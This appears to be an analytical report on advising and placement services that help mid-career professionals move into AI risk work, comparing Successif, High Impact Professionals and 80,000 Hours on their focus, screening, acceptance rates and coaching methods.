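# Mid-career advising and placement services for people moving into AI risk work

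## What these services are and why they were set up

Mid-career advising and placement services help people who already have a profession find work that reduces the risks of advanced AI. There are only a few, and most are small. They are free for job-seekers, and most rely on donations. The main ones are Successif, which concentrates on AI; High Impact Professionals (HIP), which serves people interested in any of several causes; and 80,000 Hours, an older and larger careers organisation whose advising and headhunting teams work with people at every career stage. A hospital manager, civil servant or security engineer who has started to worry about AI and wants a job addressing its risks might use any of them.

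AI risk work means paid work intended to reduce catastrophic harm from advanced AI. Some of it is technical research, but much of it is policy analysis, computer security, operations, management and communications, so people from outside computer science can do it. A mid-career professional has roughly five or more years of work experience, though each service defines the term slightly differently, and in practice they all welcome senior people too.

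The services do four kinds of work, and most do more than one. They advise people (advisees) one to one. They run group programmes, in which a cohort works through the same exercises together over some weeks. They keep talent directories, which are searchable databases of candidate profiles that employers filter themselves. They also headhunt, looking for people who might fill a vacancy that a hiring manager has described. Headhunting serves the employer, who wants one vacancy filled and may not much mind who sent the candidate, while advising serves the advisee, who wants a better career, perhaps in any of a dozen organisations.

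A transition is a move from a previous job into one that the service counts as high-impact. A placement is a position that a service says it helped someone get. The term can cover more than jobs. In its review of 2023 to mid-2025, 80,000 Hours counts volunteer projects and grant funding among the opportunities people found through its job board.

Most of these organisations grew out of effective altruism (EA), a movement whose members try to find out what helps others most and then do it. Its main causes have been global health, animal welfare and the prevention of very large catastrophes, including those AI might cause. Careers advice has been central to it for years. In the movement's own 2024 survey, 59% of respondents said 80,000 Hours was important for getting them involved, a higher share than for any other answer.

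### The gap the founders saw

Successif began in May 2022 as EA Pathfinder. When it introduced itself to the wider effective altruism (EA) movement in June 2023, it explained that its founders had believed many experienced people shared EA's values but did not work on its causes because they lacked information, misunderstood what the work involved, or faced obstacles they could not overcome alone. The founders had found little help designed for such people, and wrote that the materials from 80,000 Hours tended to serve young people.

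Advice for new graduates transfers badly to a 45-year-old, who may have to take a pay cut, move a family, and give up seniority by starting again near the bottom. Successif's advisees worried about all of these. Some had not looked for a job in many years. Others worked close to AI but had no background in machine learning, and had never heard that they might be useful in technical safety research or AI governance (making rules and policy for AI).

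The founders drew their lessons from 102 former advisees and interviewed 24 past advisees in depth. That is a reasonable basis for listing what holds people back, but everyone in the sample had already sought advice, so it is a poor guide to how many experienced professionals would move if advised.

Employers also faced a shortage of experienced people. AI safety is a young field, and its organisations have had few people to promote from within. BlueDot Impact, which teaches courses on AI safety, found in *We asked AI safety orgs about their hiring needs* that relatively few people have five years of direct experience in the field, so employers look for candidates with an excellent record on similar projects elsewhere. Successif had made much the same assumption in its 2023 pitch to organisations, offering to find somebody for the project "sitting on a desk" because it needed niche skills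 that nobody on the staff had.

### The case for experienced people

The fullest statement of the argument came in October 2023, when Successif announced a programme devoted to AI. Successif argued that if dangerous AI systems may arrive soon, the field cannot wait for newcomers to finish years of study and should look for professionals who can be useful almost at once. People with long careers also have advantages that a quick student would lack. They have had time to learn how to manage and lead, they know people outside the field, and they can draw analogies from other industries. They can also mentor the younger staff who already work on AI safety, which Successif thought the community needed. Its June introduction gives the example of a project manager who is very good at keeping people focused and can therefore raise the output of an organisation that evaluates AI systems.

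Employers have since made some of the same points. In November 2026 the AI company Anthropic was taking applications for a paid residency for established technical leaders, with no background in machine learning required. It reasoned that as AI models improve, judgment about which questions are worth working on is increasingly the scarce skill in research, and that senior people in quantitative fields often already have it. Many of Anthropic's senior researchers started out as physicists, mathematicians, neuroscientists or software engineers. The residency pays the equivalent of $350,000 to $500,000 a year, which suggests that the company takes this reasoning seriously.

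This supports part of Successif's argument, and for some of its clients. Anthropic wants professors in quantitative disciplines, technical founders and staff-level engineers (a rank well above senior). The announcement would not encourage a hospital manager, for example. BlueDot's interviews cover a broader range of roles, including policy ones, and employers hiring for those roles did look outside the field for proven people.

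Strong candidates still need some preparation, but "months, not years" seems about right. Anthropic does not expect its residents to arrive as experts, and gives each of them a mentor and time for self-study during a placement of six weeks to six months. BlueDot's employers wanted people who had engaged with AI risk seriously enough to explain in their own terms why the work matters, and who had ideally made career choices to match. That also takes preparation, but people can do it alongside a job.

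Successif's own advice in June 2023 was that someone who hoped to audit AI systems for catastrophic dangers might do better to take an ordinary auditing job first and build up skill and reputation there. This is sensible career advice, and it may well produce a better auditor. But the ordinary job takes time, which is scarce according to the October argument from urgency. The less time one thinks is left, the harder such detours are to justify.

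### How the services came to AI

When Successif introduced itself, it worked across six areas: AI safety and governance, biological risks, nuclear arms, climate change, animal welfare, and global health and development. Applicants could name more than one cause that interested them. Of the 102 former advisees, 44 had named global health and 38 had named AI safety, which means 64 had not named AI safety.

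Four months later, Successif reserved most of its one-to-one advising for people in the AI programme. Others could still join peer support and group coaching, and Successif said it might refer them elsewhere. Its practical reasons were that other services for mid-career people had multiplied and that its own team was particularly well placed to advise on AI. Its underlying reason was a belief that the time for reducing AI risk was getting short and that public attention had created political opportunities that might not last. Successif chose to focus on AI first and then looked for suitable people; going by the figures above, demand from applicants did not force the change.

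HIP began by fundraising inside companies, encouraging professionals to get their colleagues and employers to give. According to HIP (2024), the team tried various strategies and concluded that extra effort did more good when spent on moving skilled people than on moving money. In 2023 HIP launched a talent directory and the Impact Accelerator Program (IAP), a six-week group programme in which participants plan and begin a career change.

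A reader of Successif's June 2023 post asked how Successif and HIP related to each other. A representative of HIP replied that its directory, which by then held over 750 professionals, overlapped little with Successif's work, but that its group programme overlapped a fair amount, especially in peer support and in helping people get past obstacles. HIP thought the main difference was that Successif put most of its resources into AI and other long-term risks, while HIP was cause-neutral, meaning that it did not rank one cause above another. Successif replied that HIP had announced these programmes only in the past few weeks and that nobody yet knew how the services would differ.

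From 2018 to January 2021, 80,000 Hours ran a headhunting programme that drew up lists of promising candidates for hiring managers. It paused the work partly because early data suggested that advising achieved more for the money, and partly because it was running too many programmes for the size of its staff. It restarted the work in 2023 under the name "sourcing". By then its staff knew the careers of many more people, and there were many more jobs to fill in AI safety, policy and security. They also thought it more likely than before that transformative AI would arrive soon, which favours programmes that produce results quickly. Recommending a candidate to a hiring manager can matter within weeks, while advice to a student may take ten years to matter.

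In early 2025, the same belief led 80,000 Hours to focus the whole organisation's proactive effort on helping people work on a safe transition to artificial general intelligence (AGI), usually taken to mean AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people. Its job board still lists jobs in global health, climate change and animal welfare, but staff now spend less time on these areas and rely more on outside evaluators to decide which jobs to list.

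Of the three, only HIP has not shifted its focus to AI. For someone who has already settled on AI, Successif's narrow focus is an advantage because its advisers can follow one job market closely. Someone still deciding between AI and malaria has more reason to go to HIP, since advisers at 80,000 Hours and Successif work for organisations that have already chosen to focus on AI.

### What they offer in late 2026

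Successif still does what it set out to do in October 2023, but its public descriptions mostly no longer mention the rest of its old programme. *Challenges from Career Transitions and What To Expect From Advising*, from July 2025, describes Successif's advising as help for people moving into the mitigation of catastrophic AI risk, and reports more than 400 sessions with over 200 mid-career and senior professionals. An undated job notice, *Application Scorer*, also presents Successif as an advising programme for AI safety and governance, and mentions several advising tracks. Neither document describes a general track for other causes. Successif has also continued to run group workshops, including *Career transition strategies*, an online session on how to plan a move into a new field.

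The larger addition is a free 17-week course, Successif's *AI Policy Strategy Fellowship (2026)*, which teaches professionals in AI safety and policy how to turn research into legislation, regulation or advocacy. Participants complete a capstone project and write a publishable opinion piece. Successif had been moving in this direction since 2023, when it offered self-guided modules on policy analysis, advocacy and dealing with the media, both to people already in AI jobs and to those hoping for one. The fellowship teaches similar material to a cohort with mentors. It is for people who already have some expertise in the field, so newcomers still start with the advising.

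High Impact Professionals (HIP) keeps its programme in much the same format from year to year. *Applications Open for HIP's Impact Accelerator Program*, from May 2026, announced a free six-week round starting in mid-July. It is for experienced people who share EA's outlook and do not yet work at an organisation HIP considers high-impact. The 2026 programme adds a track for would-be founders, with a facilitator familiar with entrepreneurship and introductions to incubators and advisers. HIP also continues to run its talent directory.

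80,000 Hours has grown the most. It had the equivalent of about 15 full-time staff and contractors in 2020 and 37 in 2024, and 80,000 Hours' *Half-year update* (2026) put its primary staff at 50. Most of them work on things other than placing people, as the organisation also runs a podcast, a video channel and a large website, and prepared a new edition of its career guide for May 2026 with two added chapters on AI. Its advisers hold about 1,400 calls a year, its job board lists about 5,000 vacancies a year, and its sourcing team sends candidates' names to hiring managers in AI safety and governance. Unlike a commercial headhunter, the team did not pitch jobs to candidates or help employers assess them as of the mid-2025 review. For readers who don't want a call, 80,000 Hours' *How to use your career to mitigate AI risk*, revised in September 2026, gathers the free advice and job listings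 in one place.

Many other services now operate alongside these three. *Advisors*, a directory on the website AISafety.com last updated in March 2026, lists 15 active sources of free career advice. Some serve narrow groups. The Pivot Track of Safe AI Germany, for example, is for mid-career and senior people in that country. The directory also lists three services as inactive, including Arkose, which advised experienced machine-learning professionals. New services are still appearing, such as SteadRise, which supports experienced people entering AI safety and is hiring an executive team to expand.

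The table includes three related organisations because people moving into AI risk work are likely to come across them. Probably Good gives one-to-one career advice across many global problems. AI Safety Quest is a volunteer group that points people to suitable resources and communities. Impact Ops handles recruitment and other operations for nonprofits, so its clients are employers.

| Service | Whom it serves | Causes | Price to the job-seeker | What it does |
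|---|---|---|---|---|
| Successif | Mid-career and senior professionals | AI | Free | Advises; runs workshops and a policy fellowship; has offered to search for employers since 2023 |
| HIP | Mid-career and senior professionals | Several | Free | Runs a six-week group programme; keeps a talent directory |
| 80,000 Hours | People at any career stage | Mainly AI | Free | Advises; searches for employers |
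| Probably Good | People at any career stage | Several | Free | Advises |
| AI Safety Quest | Anyone who wants to help with AI safety | AI | Free | Advises, through volunteers |
| Impact Ops | Nonprofit employers | Several | Free | Recruits for employers |

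## How applicants are screened

The services are free, so each has to choose which applicants its staff will spend time on. All three look for capable people who want to do good on a large scale. They differ most in how much they expect an applicant to have already read and thought about the subject.

### What the services ask for

In June 2023 Successif was looking for competent, promising people with at least five years of professional experience. It also wanted them to be "proto-aligned" and to have a "proto-understanding" of existential risks (dangers that could wipe out humanity or permanently ruin its prospects), meaning that they needed the beginnings of the right concerns and could learn the rest later. When a reader asked, Successif said that experience across several unrelated fields counted, and that earlier changes of direction could even help because they can be a sign of flexibility.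 It generally did not count the years of a PhD, so a researcher in their early thirties could fall well short. It also looked for agency, roughly the habit of getting things done without being told to, and it made exceptions after looking at a person's whole profile.

Successif still takes only mid-career and senior people, but it may define them differently now. In a later notice for an application scorer, it describes using a weighted rubric with dealbreakers to rate each application and recommend an advising track. Successif wants a scorer who can see potential as well as credentials, which is consistent with the exceptions it made in 2023. The notice includes neither a five-year minimum nor a rule about PhDs. Either might still be in the rubric, or Successif might have dropped it. Someone with four years of work experience and a good reason to apply should probably do so.

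For the IAP round that began in October 2026, High Impact Professionals (HIP) kept its usual criteria of experience, an "EA-aligned" outlook and no current job at a high-impact organisation. It calls these guidelines, and tells people who don't meet them to apply anyway if they expect to benefit. The criterion about current employers makes sense for a programme meant to move people into high-impact organisations. But it also counts against people who already work at one and want to move into AI safety, such as a finance manager at GiveWell, a charity evaluator that HIP lists among its participants' high-impact destinations.

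It is harder to tell how much alignment with effective altruism (EA) the programme requires. High Impact Professionals (HIP) advertised the previous round on the EA Forum, the movement's discussion site, with a post that opened by asking for "EA-aligned" professionals. Its version for LessWrong, a forum with many readers interested in AI, asked for "impact-focused" ones. This may only be marketing, but it suggests that HIP cares more about whether applicants share EA's outlook than whether they identify with EA.

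Applicants for the October round had to submit a form by 20 September, five weeks before the round started, and could ask staff questions at a webinar before applying. In the form for the first round, High Impact Professionals also asked applicants what was holding them back, and it planned part of the programme around their answers.

80,000 Hours does not require a minimum amount of experience. According to its *Get free, personalised advice on your highest-impact career*, the form takes about ten minutes and needs only a couple of paragraphs on the applicant's current thinking, and most people hear back within about two weeks. The advisers look for people who make social impact a main career goal, take an analytical approach to it, want to work on one of the organisation's priority problems (especially AI) and could excel in a demanding career. They also want applicants to know the basic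 ideas in the 80,000 Hours career guide. As a rule of thumb, it is enough to have read the guide or a book such as Toby Ord's *The Precipice*, or taken an introductory course, and liked the ideas.

Software makes the first assessment of applications to 80,000 Hours. The organisation developed the criteria from more than 20,000 applications that staff had reviewed by hand and over 6,000 advising calls. When 80,000 Hours is highly confident that a staff member would have made the same decision as the software, it may act on that decision without further human review. Staff check samples of these decisions from time to time, and applicants can ask for a second review by email. In an older version of its page *Free, personalised, and impact-focused career advising*, 80,000 Hours described the same arrangement but also wrote "We read every application individually", which seems inconsistent with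 acting on some software decisions without human review. The current page no longer has that sentence.

### How many get in

Only 80,000 Hours publishes enough data to estimate an acceptance rate. The table uses the yearly totals from its mid-2025 review, and the ratio in the fourth column is calculated from those totals.

| Year | Applications | Calls | Calls per 100 applications | Average usefulness rating (1–7) |
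|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 909 | 284 | 31 | 5.91 |
| 2021 | 2,193 | 831 | 38 | 5.98 |
| 2022 | 5,663 | 1,423 | 25 | 5.88 |
| 2023 | 7,949 | 1,507 | 19 | 5.91 |
| 2024 | 9,444 | 1,317 | 14 | 6.03 |

The 2024 figure of 14 calls per 100 applications is only roughly an acceptance rate. Some calls are with former advisees, and some accepted applicants presumably never book. A person who applies in December may not speak to an adviser until January. People can also apply again after a rejection, so the 9,444 applications may have come from fewer people. More recently, advisers have begun offering calls to talented people who never applied.

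The fall from 38 to 14 percent could have happened without a stricter screen if advertising brought in many applicants who were never likely to get a call. Between the start of 2023 and mid-2025, 80,000 Hours spent $4.8 million on social media advertising and YouTube sponsorships, then concluded that the ads were not attracting especially promising people as cheaply as it wanted. An experienced engineer who has read the career guide probably has a much better than one in seven chance of getting a call.

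By mid-2025, 80,000 Hours had raised its bar for applicants, citing a shortage of advisers as one reason. It estimated that this cut the number of calls by about 20%. A cut of that size to the 2024 figures would leave about 11 calls per 100 applications. Yet 80,000 Hours expected to hold around 1,400 calls in 2025, slightly more than in 2024. Perhaps the calls it offered to people who had not applied made up the difference.

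The only information on Successif's admission rate is an undated EA Forum comment. In it, a team member wrote on Successif's behalf that the organization had expanded its capacity and was "currently admitting a high rate of applicants". The comment gives no figure, and the rate may have changed since.

HIP's announcements give the number of participants but not applicants, so its acceptance rate is unknown. The first seven rounds had 359 participants and the first nine had 569, so rounds eight and nine averaged 105 people each, about twice the earlier average. HIP may have found more good applicants, accepted a larger share of them, or both.

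In autumn 2026 High Impact Professionals (HIP) advertised for a recruitment manager to take over selecting participants, which it called "the step that currently limits how many people we can help". The job is ideally full-time and pays $60,000 to $80,000 a year, or more for an outstanding candidate. Successif's scorer works two or three hours a week at $30 an hour, or at most $90 a week. HIP's earlier concern was a shortage of high-quality applicants, which *Impact Accelerator Program*, its funding request from the time of the third round, listed among the things that could make the programme fail.

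### Strict and loose screening

A loose screen uses up advisers' time on people whom no employer will hire. A strict one saves that time, but it also selects people who were likely to succeed anyway, so a service's success rate can greatly overstate how much it helped them.

Suppose 100 people apply. Twenty are outstanding, and 50% of them would find a job in the field without advice and 60% with it. Thirty are capable but unsure how to enter the field, and 10% of them would find a job without advice and 30% with it. The remaining 50 would have no chance without advice and a 2% chance with it.

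| Whom the service advises | People advised | Find a job | Would have found one anyway | Extra jobs found | Extra jobs per 10 people advised |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The outstanding | 20 | 12 | 10 | 2 | 1.0 |
| The capable but lost | 30 | 9 | 3 | 6 | 2.0 |
| Everyone | 100 | 22 | 13 | 9 | 0.9 |

The service that advises only outstanding people can report a 60% success rate, twice that of the service that advises capable people who are unsure what to do. But it produces half as many extra jobs (ones people would not have found without the service) per person advised. Advising everyone produces the most extra jobs but requires five times as many advisers as advising only outstanding people. If donors look mainly at the success rate, a service will be tempted to select people who hardly need its help.

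The main objection is that the table counts all jobs as equal. Replying to a reader of HIP's funding request, its executive director, Nina Friedrich, said that the top candidate for a mid-career or senior role is often significantly stronger than the next. If she is right, two extra outstanding people in important jobs could easily be worth more than six good ones. The best screen depends on how steeply value rises with ability, and nobody has measured that well. It is also hard to tell from two paragraphs whether an applicant is capable but lacks direction or is unlikely to succeed at all.

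80,000 Hours says it wants to talk to the people it can help most, which in principle favours the middle group. But most of its listed criteria concern how able and committed a person already is, and those are also signs that the person would manage alone. Screeners can judge ability from a form much more easily than they can judge whether a conversation would change what the applicant does. 80,000 Hours also tells rejected applicants that the decision sometimes depends on luck, such as whether an adviser knows of a suitable vacancy that week.

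Advisees' usefulness ratings are a weak test of whether choosing applicants more carefully led to much better calls. If it did, ratings should have risen as the share of applications leading to a call fell. The average rose only from 5.91 in 2020 to 6.03 in 2024. But scores this close to the top of a seven-point scale have little room to rise, and a very able advisee may give a six out of politeness to a call that changed nothing.

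Group programmes have a further reason to be strict. HIP's sessions depend on participants advising one another, so a weak participant makes them less useful for everyone else. In *Learnings from running programs for busy people (MCF 2025 memo)*, Friedrich (2025) offers the theory that the main danger of admitting weaker people is that the top performers will drop out. Her evidence is that after the first week participants most often praise the calibre of the group. This shows that they enjoy strong company, but HIP would have to run some less selective cohorts to learn whether they would leave without it. The theory is still plausible, since busy senior people can easily skip an optional video call. One-to-one advising doesn't carry this risk, because a poor choice wastes only the adviser's and the applicant's time.

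High Impact Professionals (HIP) and 80,000 Hours are also building services that need little or no selection. 80,000 Hours has an experimental AI adviser that accepts a CV and suggests jobs, and anyone can use it without applying. In 2025 HIP launched a Career Impact Track as a "more scalable complement" to the IAP, and it is now considering a self-guided programme open to anyone. This seems right, because the argument for strict selection is that staff time and group places are scarce, and an extra user of a workbook or chatbot takes up neither. Open services also make a wrong rejection less harmful.

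### Screening for values

All three services screen for motivation as well as ability, with good reason. The employers BlueDot interviewed look for serious engagement with AI risk, so introducing them to a candidate who doesn't care about it probably won't lead to a hire. 80,000 Hours finds that it gives more helpful advice to people who have engaged with its material before applying. This is plausible, since an adviser who has only one call with an applicant can give more specific advice if they don't have to cover the basics. A service that wants to reduce catastrophic risk also gains little by helping someone who only wants a well-paid job in AI. In October 2023, Successif published only part of its research on AI jobs, to avoid helping "non-impact oriented individuals" get the same jobs.

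An application form measures motivation poorly. It shows whether a person can write about impact in the expected way, which a careerist can learn from one book and a sincere outsider may never have had reason to learn. Automation might make this worse, because criteria drawn from thousands of earlier decisions tend to reproduce the preferences behind them. If past reviewers favored applicants who used familiar vocabulary, the software may favor them too. 80,000 Hours says it tests the system rigorously for fairness, but the tests it describes compare the software's decisions with those of its staff, so they would not reveal a bias that the staff share.

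Modesty causes a similar problem. Successif noticed that many of the women it advised played down their accomplishments in interviews, and people presumably do the same on forms. 80,000 Hours acknowledges that gender, race and social background affect how readily people mention their achievements, and encourages applicants from underrepresented groups to try anyway. That may bring in more applications, but it does not help reviewers identify applicants who have undersold themselves.

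A values test also undermines one reason for recruiting mid-career people, which is to bring new contacts and ideas into the field. Applicants who already use the field's vocabulary are on average the least likely to do this. Successif's 2023 standard, which required only the beginnings of concern, avoids this problem better than a reading requirement does. A service can reasonably require applicants to take catastrophic risk from AI seriously, but testing their knowledge of effective altruism literature is much less useful, because an interested person can catch up in a few weeks.

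One hypothetical applicant is a security engineer who has spent fifteen years protecting a bank's systems. She has started to worry that criminals or a hostile government could steal a powerful AI model, and wants to help prevent it. She has never heard of effective altruism and has not compared AI with pandemics or malaria as a use of her career. By Successif's 2023 criteria she should get in easily, because she has three times the experience it asked for, a skill that AI companies need, and a real if narrow concern about the risk. She meets 80,000 Hours' tests of ability and interest in AI, but could well be turned down because she doesn't know the basic ideas, and two paragraphs about network security would give a reviewer little sign that she thinks analytically about social impact. HIP's decision is harder to predict, since she is not "EA-aligned" in any sense she would recognise, but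 its invitation to apply anyway is meant for people like her.

She could read the career guide over a weekend or two and apply to 80,000 Hours again, probably with much better odds. The reading might help her choose between jobs, but it would not make her better at protecting an AI model. If she wants to talk to someone this month, she should start with Successif.

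## How one-to-one advising and group coaching work

### From first session to job offer

If Successif accepts the security engineer, it matches her with an adviser who suits her needs and background. The two hold calls for as long as her move takes, which could be weeks or many months.

In the early calls, Successif's advisers ask about family commitments, money and location, and compare the advisee's skills with what particular roles require. An advisee who has worked in bank security for fifteen years may be missing only a few skills. She might need to learn how AI companies store and run their models, for example, but could probably skip the mathematics of training them.

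Once she has chosen a direction, the adviser helps her turn it into action items and checks her progress at later sessions. She might agree to rewrite her CV and contact five people who do security work at AI companies. When she starts applying, the adviser comments on her application materials, holds mock interviews with her and helps her prepare for conferences. Between calls, she can talk to others making similar moves in a Discord chat group. Successif may also introduce her to employers, but she makes most of the approaches herself.

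Successif says it cannot guarantee a job, and it does not apply, network or interview on anyone's behalf. Its advisers do not tell people what to do. They offer emotional support and help with confidence, but they are not trained as therapists and ask people who need deeper help to see a professional. That boundary must be hard to keep, since fear is a large part of what advisees talk about on the calls.

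By July 2025, Successif had held about two sessions per person advised, which seems few for a service that offers an "ongoing advising relationship". Some of those people had presumably just started, and the figure doesn't include emails. Still, the typical advisee probably gets a few hours of an adviser's attention and does most of the work alone.

Some of the moves that follow are large. A school principal with project management experience was offered a job as a research manager at an AI governance think tank, and a digital designer became a project director at an organisation working on AI alignment (getting AI systems to do what people intend). Other Successif advisees keep the same occupation and change only their employer, as the security engineer most likely would.

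### Two ways to choose a direction

In 2023 Successif used two frameworks to help people decide what to aim for. One was ikigai, a Japanese word for a person's reason for living. In careers advice it usually means looking for work that the person loves, does well and can get paid for, and that the world needs. Successif found that going through these four conditions was a positive way to start a relationship with an advisee. Discussing what the world needs also gave advisers a natural point to raise the question of which global problems matter most.

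The engineer is good at security, banks will pay her for it, and AI companies need it. Her adviser would have to find out whether she still loves it after fifteen years. Ikigai's four questions are a good way to start that conversation, but if she no longer loves the work, they give her no way to decide how much enjoyment to trade for usefulness, or how much salary to trade for either. Mid-career people regularly face these conflicts because the job that pays best is often the one they already have.

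The other framework came from Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of GiveWell. He uses "aptitude" to mean a broad strength, such as running an organisation or explaining complicated things to the public, that a person can use in many jobs and on many problems. He advises people to find an aptitude that suits them and become very good at it, and to worry less about landing a particular post in a particular cause. If a different problem turns out to be the most important in five years, they can apply the same strength to it.

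Successif drew three rules for its advisers from this. Advisers look for what a person does best now and what they might become extremely good at. They favour building on that strength over chasing a specific role, unless the person has a direct route to something more valuable that would not otherwise happen. They also give weight to fit, which they judge from evidence such as feedback from colleagues, whether the person enjoys the work, and whether they could keep it up for years. Successif discouraged people from taking a job only because they had calculated that it would do a lot of good and had been offered it.

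Karnofsky's advice suits a 25-year-old better than it suits most of Successif's clients, who have already spent a decade or two building a strength and mainly need to decide where to use it. The framework is still useful to an experienced manager who believes she must become a machine-learning researcher to contribute, because it directs her attention to managing.

Successif's narrower focus has also made either framework less necessary. An advisee in 2023 might have been choosing between AI and animal welfare, so "what the world needs" was still an open question. People who apply to an AI-only service have mostly answered it. By 2025 Successif was describing its advising in more practical terms, as help with strategy, skill gaps and keeping to a plan.

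### What holds people back

Successif recorded three kinds of obstacles among its first 102 advisees, 43 of whom were women. The first was fear, including worries about pay, moving, seniority and change itself after years in one field. The second was a lack of confidence, credentials, contacts, knowledge of the new field, job security or suitable jobs to apply for. The third was not knowing how to do certain things, such as find a use for a niche skill, navigate the job market again, or ask for what they are worth.

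Successif did not say how many advisees face each of these obstacles, so outsiders can't tell whether the pay cut stops half of all advisees or only a few. In 2025, Successif also named guilt towards family, a long-standing team or even the current employer as an obstacle.

Coaching can help with some of these much more than others. An adviser can correct a false belief in a single call, and someone who has not written a CV since 2009 can learn to write one. But the list also includes "suitable jobs" and "competence / suitability", and people who lack either are right to see a problem. Making them more confident does not create vacancies. People who fear a pay cut are often right too, and the useful response is to draw up a household budget.

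Successif tends to treat self-doubt as a mistake. It lists thoughts such as "I am too old for a transition" and recommends asking "why" repeatedly until the belief turns out to have no real evidence behind it. This may be right for a school principal who thinks she has nothing to offer. However, Successif also tells advisees that AI risk jobs attract hundreds of applicants, and sometimes more than a thousand, so an applicant who thinks "I will probably not get this one" is nearly always right. An adviser has to separate that realistic expectation from the belief "I am not good enough", which may well be false.

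Its answer to the second thought is to make rejection ordinary. One advisee set monthly targets of five declined applications and five unanswered LinkedIn messages. Another suggestion is a reward card on which every tenth rejection earns a dinner with a friend. The idea is sensible, though it sounds silly, because a rejection target is in effect a target for attempts, which a job-seeker can control, unlike the number of offers she gets in a month.

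Some of these problems were more severe for women. Successif found that qualified women often applied for jobs below their level. Advisers told women who doubted their qualifications for a post to apply anyway, since the employer would not select them if they were unqualified. This is good advice as long as applying takes little effort, because it leaves the judgment to the employer, who has better information. Successif also ran women-only workshops. Its preliminary evaluation found that they helped participants describe their accomplishments better to employers.

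#### Giving permission

Successif reported that a surprisingly high proportion of advisees already knew what they wanted to do and just needed someone to say yes. It called this "giving permission" and considered it the easiest thing an adviser can do. Advisers gave people permission to leave a corporate job for a cause they cared about, to turn down a post even though collaborators were making them feel guilty, or to write to someone they admired and had thought unreachable. The next step was for advisees to learn to give themselves permission.

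The theory behind this is transactional analysis, a school of psychology founded by the psychiatrist Eric Berne. According to the theory, people absorb unspoken orders in childhood and keep obeying them. In Successif's example, a child whom adults constantly hush grows into an adult who apologises on entering a room. Permission could work even if the theory is wrong, because someone who has spent a year wondering whether a plan is mad may learn something when a well-informed stranger hears it and doesn't think so.

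One danger is that advisers at these services are rarely neutral. Successif exists to move people into AI risk work, and it can count an advisee who leaves their job as a success in a way that it can't count one who sensibly stays. The advisee, not the adviser, also bears the financial risk of leaving. Advisers can freely give people permission to write to a stranger, because an advisee loses nothing if it goes badly. Before giving someone permission to resign, they should ask about savings and how many employers have shown interest so far.

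### Meeting people, small projects and too much study

Successif's 2025 advice prioritizes networking over sending applications, because a recommendation from someone who knows the candidate sets her apart from a thousand other applicants. Successif claims that networking is far more effective than applying for twenty jobs with hundreds of applicants each. If 500 people apply for each of twenty jobs and all have equal chances, someone who applies for all twenty has about a 4% chance of getting at least one offer. Strong candidates have better odds, but they also compete with each other.

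Successif also cites a figure that about half of new jobs in the United States are never advertised. The figure covers the whole economy and may not hold for a small field in which 80,000 Hours lists thousands of vacancies on a public job board.

One advisee spoke to about 100 people before finding a role that seemed an excellent fit. The advisee later thought the conversations had helped a great deal, and one eventually led to a referral. If each took an hour, including the messages to arrange it, they took about two and a half working weeks in total, which is a lot to fit around a full-time job but far less time than a master's degree takes. Other advisees needed only a few conversations.

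Another advisee, who knew about leading people and evaluating programmes, volunteered for four organisations. The commitments were small, ranging from a single two-hour workshop for a leadership team to an hour a week for three months. None of the organisations had advertised for help. The advisee approached each with a specific offer that met one of its needs, and the work led to an invitation to join the advisory board of an AI risk organisation.

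Both stories are about people who succeeded, and Successif picked them for that reason. Someone else may have spoken to 100 people and still be looking. An advisory board seat is also not a salaried job. The volunteering case is persuasive because a leadership team that has sat through a good two-hour workshop has learned something about the person who ran it that they couldn't have learned from a CV, and the volunteer has learned whether she likes working with them.

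Successif recommends other small projects for the same reason. Advisees can replicate a published paper, test AI systems for a bounty, write an opinion piece, start a newsletter or take on freelance work. The security engineer could write a few pages on which of a bank's defences would stop someone from stealing an AI model. An employer could read them in ten minutes, and the engineer would have to learn the parts of the subject she doesn't yet know in order to write them.

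An advisee should be wary of taking another course. Successif noticed that some advisees spend too much time learning because it feels safer than applying for jobs or approaching strangers, and it warns against letting study become "productive procrastination". A course has a syllabus and an end date, and it carries no risk of rejection. Advisers therefore help people decide which gaps would matter to an employer and leave the rest. The advice is hard to apply to oneself because newcomers do need to learn some things, as BlueDot's interviews with employers made clear. A fair test might be whether the person can name the job application that the next course would improve.

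### Six weeks in a group

High Impact Professionals' Impact Accelerator Program covers many of the same topics as one-to-one advising, but with a group instead of an adviser. Each week, participants are expected to do two to three hours of individual work and attend a 90-minute video session, a total of 21 to 27 hours over six weeks. They first explore the kinds of work open to them, then write an impact plan with concrete steps and start to carry it out. By the end, each should be able to say how they could do the most good with their career and what they will do next.

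In the first week, after a short introduction, participants pair off in breakout rooms to get to know one another. The early tasks are deliberately small but visible to other people. Friedrich's examples are adding a personal mission statement to a LinkedIn profile and contacting people at organisations the participant might want to join. Each week builds on the one before, partly so that missing one is "more painful".

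From the second week, the sessions include what HIP calls masterminds, in which one participant describes the biggest barrier or uncertainty holding up their career change and the others suggest ideas and actions. Facilitators and the rest of the small group also comment on each person's plan. HIP sends a weekly message encouraging everyone to book a call with another participant, and shares a slide deck of participants' short biographies and goals to help them choose whom to call. A Slack channel for celebrating progress gets a lot of use.

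HIP also encourages participants to pledge part of their income to charity. Friedrich's reason is that most career changes happen months after the six-week programme ends, while a pledge is something useful that participants can do straight away, without waiting for an employer. The rejection target is based on the same idea, but a pledge doesn't help participants get a job.

The programme has become more practical since it began. In the first round, in 2023, High Impact Professionals planned two weeks on the principles of effective altruism, two on the paths open to professionals and two on overcoming barriers. Participants now spend much more of the programme writing a plan and starting on it, and the weekly workload has grown by about an hour. The two co-founders led the first round, but volunteers now run almost all the groups.

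According to High Impact Professionals, each group met twice more after the six weeks, and participants could then join monthly alumni sessions. These later meetings may matter more than they seem to. A participant who finishes in early December with a good plan still has the applications and most of the rejections ahead of her, but she no longer has a group expecting to hear from her every week.

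High Impact Professionals thinks the IAP differs from other programmes in its community support and its structured way of dealing with personal blockers. A group probably does help more than an adviser with fear and isolation. A participant who is afraid of starting again at 45 can hear from five other people with the same fear, and one of them may have a good idea. The group will be worse at telling her which AI companies need security engineers or whether a given post is beyond her, since most of the others are also new to the field and not all of them will be interested in AI.

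#### The self-guided version

The Career Impact Track has nearly the same content as the IAP, without the groups. Participants work through a workbook on their own, and High Impact Professionals (HIP) matches them with someone to keep them accountable and sends weekly nudges. HIP ran a pilot alongside a 2025 round of the IAP. By September 2025 it had produced 11 giving pledges and no confirmed career changes. It was too early to conclude anything from the lack of career changes, because most IAP participants who change jobs also take longer than that. HIP has since put a version of the workbook online for anyone to use.

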